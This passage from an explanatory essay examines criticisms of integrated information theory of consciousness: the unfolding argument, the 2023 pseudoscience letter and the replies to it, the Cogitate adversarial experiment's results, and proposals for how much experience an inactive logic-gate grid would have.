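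These results don't clearly support Tononi's theory. A clinical review, *Advances in local field potential research in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, calls the index "a direct IIT operationalization". Mediano and colleagues disagree, because the index can in theory be high even if the response hardly spreads, so a high value doesn't guarantee integration. The pulse also disturbs only one place in the brain, whereas Φ depends on what would happen if you put every part into every possible state.

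Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood*, add that the index is a proxy for Φ and not an approximation to it. Newton's theory approximates a rocket's path, because physicists can calculate how far its prediction will differ from that of Einstein's theory. A country's gross domestic product is only a proxy for its standard of living, because no formula connects the two. Nobody can say how far the complexity index is from a brain's Φ, because a brain's Φ isn't well defined. The formula for Φ assumes that a system's present state fixes the probabilities of its next state, but in the usual models of the brain those probabilities also depend on earlier states.

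Researchers have also tried measures closer to Φ, with mixed results. Mediano and colleagues describe one study of anaesthesia in which integration fell in one frequency band, and another in which a different measure fell in one band and rose in all the others. Psychedelic drugs make brain activity more varied but less connected, which is hard to represent with a single number.

*Separating weak integrated information theory into inspired and aspirational approaches* (2023) objects that the weak version keeps two of Tononi's axioms, information and integration, and drops the rest for no good reason. Without the axiom that an experience exists for its subject, "information" could mean an encoded message, and then we would have to ask who reads it. The paper distinguishes research that is only inspired by the theory from "aspirational" research, which compromises on the measures but still aims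 to test the theory itself. This distinction matters for finding out whether Tononi is right, but doctors can use the complexity index either way.

### The unfolding argument

Some critics think that no experiment could test the strong version properly. In 2019 Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger, Kathryn Hess and Michael Herzog published what they called the unfolding argument. It has four main steps:

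1. Researchers find out about other people's experiences from what those people do, such as speaking or pressing a button.
2. For any network with loops, someone could in principle build a network without loops that responds to every input in nearly the same way.
3. The network with loops may have a high Φ, but the one without loops has a Φ of zero.
4. So according to integrated information theory, one of them can be conscious and the other not, although no experiment that relies on their responses could tell them apart.

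Suppose a network sends signals round its loops ten times before it gives an answer. To unfold it, you could build ten copies of the network in a row and have each copy pass its signals to the next instead of back to itself. The row gives the same answer without any loops.

If we believe what both networks report, the theory is wrong about the one without loops. If we don't, we seem to have little reason to believe the human reports that supported the theory. Doerig and his co-authors concluded from this dilemma that theories of this kind are either false or unscientific.

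Other theories may have the same problem as Tononi's. In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel explains how he and Johannes Kleiner generalised the argument. A theory predicts someone's experience from one kind of fact, such as the wiring of their brain, and experimenters infer it from another, usually a report. If the two kinds of fact can vary independently, we can replace the system with one that gives the same reports but for which the theory makes a different prediction. Otherwise, the prediction can never conflict with the report, so the theory can't be proved wrong and is trivial. Hoel and Kleiner thought the two could vary independently under every current theory they knew of.

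Tononi's side can answer the first half of Doerig's dilemma by holding, as Ellia and colleagues do, that reports are only tools for studying experience. Two systems could then give the same reports but differ in what they experience, or in whether they experience anything. For example, a recording of someone saying "ouch" sounds like the person, but nobody thinks the recording is in pain. This answer shows how the theory could be true of the unfolded network, but not how anyone could find out whether it is.

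We could keep the theory testable by counting only experiments on systems we already know to be conscious, such as people. Nobody has unfolded a human brain, and we have good reason to trust most of people's reports. But this restriction also rules out any test on a grid, which has a high Φ and almost no behaviour. The unfolded network poses the opposite problem, since it behaves like a conscious being but has no Φ.

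### "Pseudoscience"

On 15 September 2023, researchers posted a letter online arguing that integrated information theory should be labelled pseudoscience. According to Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*, 124 scholars had signed it. They included Baars, Dennett and Frankish. The signatories were responding to press reports about an experiment, described below, that compared integrated information theory with a version of Baars's theory.

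The signatories wrote that the theory implies an inactive grid of logic gates could be conscious, "possibly even more so than humans", as could very early fetuses, organoids (small pieces of human brain tissue grown in a dish) and, on some interpretations, plants. Given these "panpsychist commitments", they wrote, the label should apply until someone could test the theory as a whole. They didn't argue that the theory must be false because of these examples.

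So in the letter, the grid is a reason to demand strong evidence, while the label rests on the charge that such evidence isn't available. The unfolding argument would be just as powerful without the grid. If the theory were testable, the grid would make it hard to believe but not unscientific.

Aaronson's original objection fits poorly with the objection that the theory can't be tested. He called the theory "demonstrably wrong" because of what it implies about simple circuits, and if he was right, it had already failed a test. But if nobody can test the theory, our opinion about the grid isn't a test either, and we can say at most that the theory has a very low starting probability.

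Hoel responded the next day in *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. He had done his doctorate with Tononi but had just published a book partly about the theory's failures. He pointed out that all five news articles cited in the letter had described the experiment's results as ambiguous or mixed. He also argued that nobody has tested any other theory of consciousness as a whole. He accepted that the grid might be counterintuitive, but said that on Tononi's theory it would have only a bare awareness of space.

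Hoel argued, more interestingly, that other theories avoid such results only because they are vague. If someone stated exactly what counts as a global workspace, someone else could build a ridiculous device that met the conditions, such as an enormous mechanical bulletin board, and the theory would imply that the device was conscious. This seems likely, though a bulletin board that did everything a workspace does for a person might be less absurd than the grid, because it would at least be using its information.

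Many researchers who doubted the theory also disliked the label. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who co-wrote the 2022 paper on weak integrated information theory, called the label inflammatory. Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* quotes Chalmers comparing it to "dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute". The Conversation's *Nobody knows how consciousness works* cites a survey of consciousness researchers from 2018 and 2019, in which almost half the respondents thought the theory probably or definitely promising.

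*What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Neuroscience*, sets out the critics' case more fully. Its many supporters include Carruthers, Michel, Phillips and Owen. Zimmer (2025) reported in *The New York Times* that the critics objected to the experiment because it hadn't tested the fundamental parts of the theory, which is about much more than brains.

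Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* (2025), replied that the original letter had "much fervor and little fact". They saw the accusation as a sign of crisis in the dominant approach, which explains consciousness by what a system computes. Their own approach starts from experience itself. Gomez-Marin and Seth, in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* (2025), examined the accusation and tried to draw positive lessons for the field.

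A clash between two approaches may explain some of the hostility, but it doesn't explain Aaronson's. He accepts the hard problem and doesn't think that behaviour proves consciousness, yet he still can't believe that the grid is conscious. A theory that starts from experience also still needs a test, because Tononi and his critics can all start from the same experience, such as a toothache, and disagree about what else could have it.

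### What the experiment tested

The experiment behind the letter was an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree in advance on what each theory predicts. Cogitate Consortium, Ferrante and colleagues (2025) published the full results in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The co-authors include Tononi, Koch, Boly, Chalmers and Stanislas Dehaene, who helped to develop the neuronal version of workspace theory.

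The researchers showed 256 people clearly visible pictures of faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each picture stayed on the screen for half a second, one second or a second and a half, while participants looked out for particular targets. The researchers recorded brain activity with scanners, with magnetic sensors outside the head, or with electrodes that surgeons had already implanted in patients with epilepsy. They tested three main pairs of predictions:

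| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the information about what people see? | Mainly at the back of the cortex | At the front as well | Category of picture in both; direction of a face only at the back |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the picture | A burst when it appears and another when it disappears | Lasting activity at the back; a burst at the front when the picture appeared, but generally none when it disappeared |
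| Which areas synchronise their activity? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | Front and back, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back; some synchrony between front and back |

Both theories got some predictions right and some wrong. The missing synchrony was the most serious result for integrated information theory, because the theory ties experience to connections among areas at the back of the brain. The missing second burst was a similar problem for workspace theory.

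The researchers tested Tononi's proposal about where the relevant structure is in human brains and how it shows up in recordings, not the idea that consciousness is integrated information. As Barrett and colleagues point out, the researchers didn't even use a proxy for Φ. Tononi could revise his proposal without changing the theory's mathematics.

Chis-Ciure (2026), in *No Support Beyond Reach*, warns that supporters of a theory can easily exploit this distinction by crediting the whole theory when a prediction succeeds and blaming the electrodes or the choice of frequency band when it fails. He proposes that a successful prediction should support a part of a theory only if its failure would have counted against that same part, and that researchers should record this before they see the data.

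Part of his argument is simple probability. Suppose a result has an 80% chance of occurring if the core of a theory is true and a 50% chance if it is false. The chance that it doesn't occur is then 20% if the core is true and 50% if it is false, so its absence would count against the core. Anyone who denies this can't claim the result as support for the core when it does occur.

The same reasoning applies to the claim that the grid is conscious. Areas at the back of the brain failed to stay synchronised, but nobody had agreed to give up the claim if that happened. Nor would sustained synchronisation have been a reason to believe it.

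A better test isn't yet practical because the only systems whose Φ researchers can calculate are too simple to report any experience. Until researchers have both a Φ value and a report for the same system, they can't check whether Φ and experience are correlated, even in people.

Another planned collaboration, INTREPID, should come closer to testing the claim about the grid. According to integrated information theory, neurons that are silent but able to fire contribute to experience, while neurons that can't fire don't. The researchers plan to compare the effects of neurons that are merely inactive with those of neurons they have temporarily disabled. A difference in experience would support one of the theory's strangest claims, which the argument for a conscious inactive grid also depends on. However, Barrett and colleagues note that real neurons are never completely silent. The neurons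 would also be part of an otherwise active brain, so the result wouldn't show that a silent grid on its own has experiences.

### Shrinking the grid's experience

Barrett and colleagues have also tried to make the grid less of a problem for the theory. They accept that an inactive grid's Φ grows without limit as the grid gets larger, but deny that the grid has a lot of consciousness. They suggest replacing Φ with at least three measures: the average of Φ over time, how much the contents of experience change, and how complex those contents are. An inactive grid would score very high on the first, but zero on the second and as low as possible on the third, because it would only ever experience the same empty space. They conclude that its consciousness would be minimal, whatever its size.

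This is a more believable description of the grid, but it relies too much on change to measure experience. A toothache that stayed the same for an hour wouldn't be a small experience just because it never varied. Barrett and colleagues even say that the grid would have one experience when someone assembled it and no more while it remained inactive, which makes it unclear whether the first experience ends or continues. They also admit that it isn't clear which aspect of experience Φ captures, which was Pautz's complaint. If a system can have an unlimited Φ and hardly any consciousness, Φ is a poor measure of the amount of consciousness, and Tononi's theory needs a different one.

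According to integrated information theory, tiny conscious systems fill all of space. Barrett and colleagues propose calling what most of these systems have "proto-consciousness" and keeping "consciousness" for systems whose structure is complex enough to bear at least some comparison with an ordinary waking moment of a human adult. They hope this might ease worries about giving moral rights to far too many things.

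This is surprisingly close to what Aaronson wanted, and it comes from researchers who are much more sympathetic to the theory. But he wanted a new word because he thought the grid's property wasn't consciousness. Barrett and colleagues would use theirs for systems that, if the theory is right, have some experience, however slight. A new word won't satisfy someone who objects to the claim that a grid has experiences.
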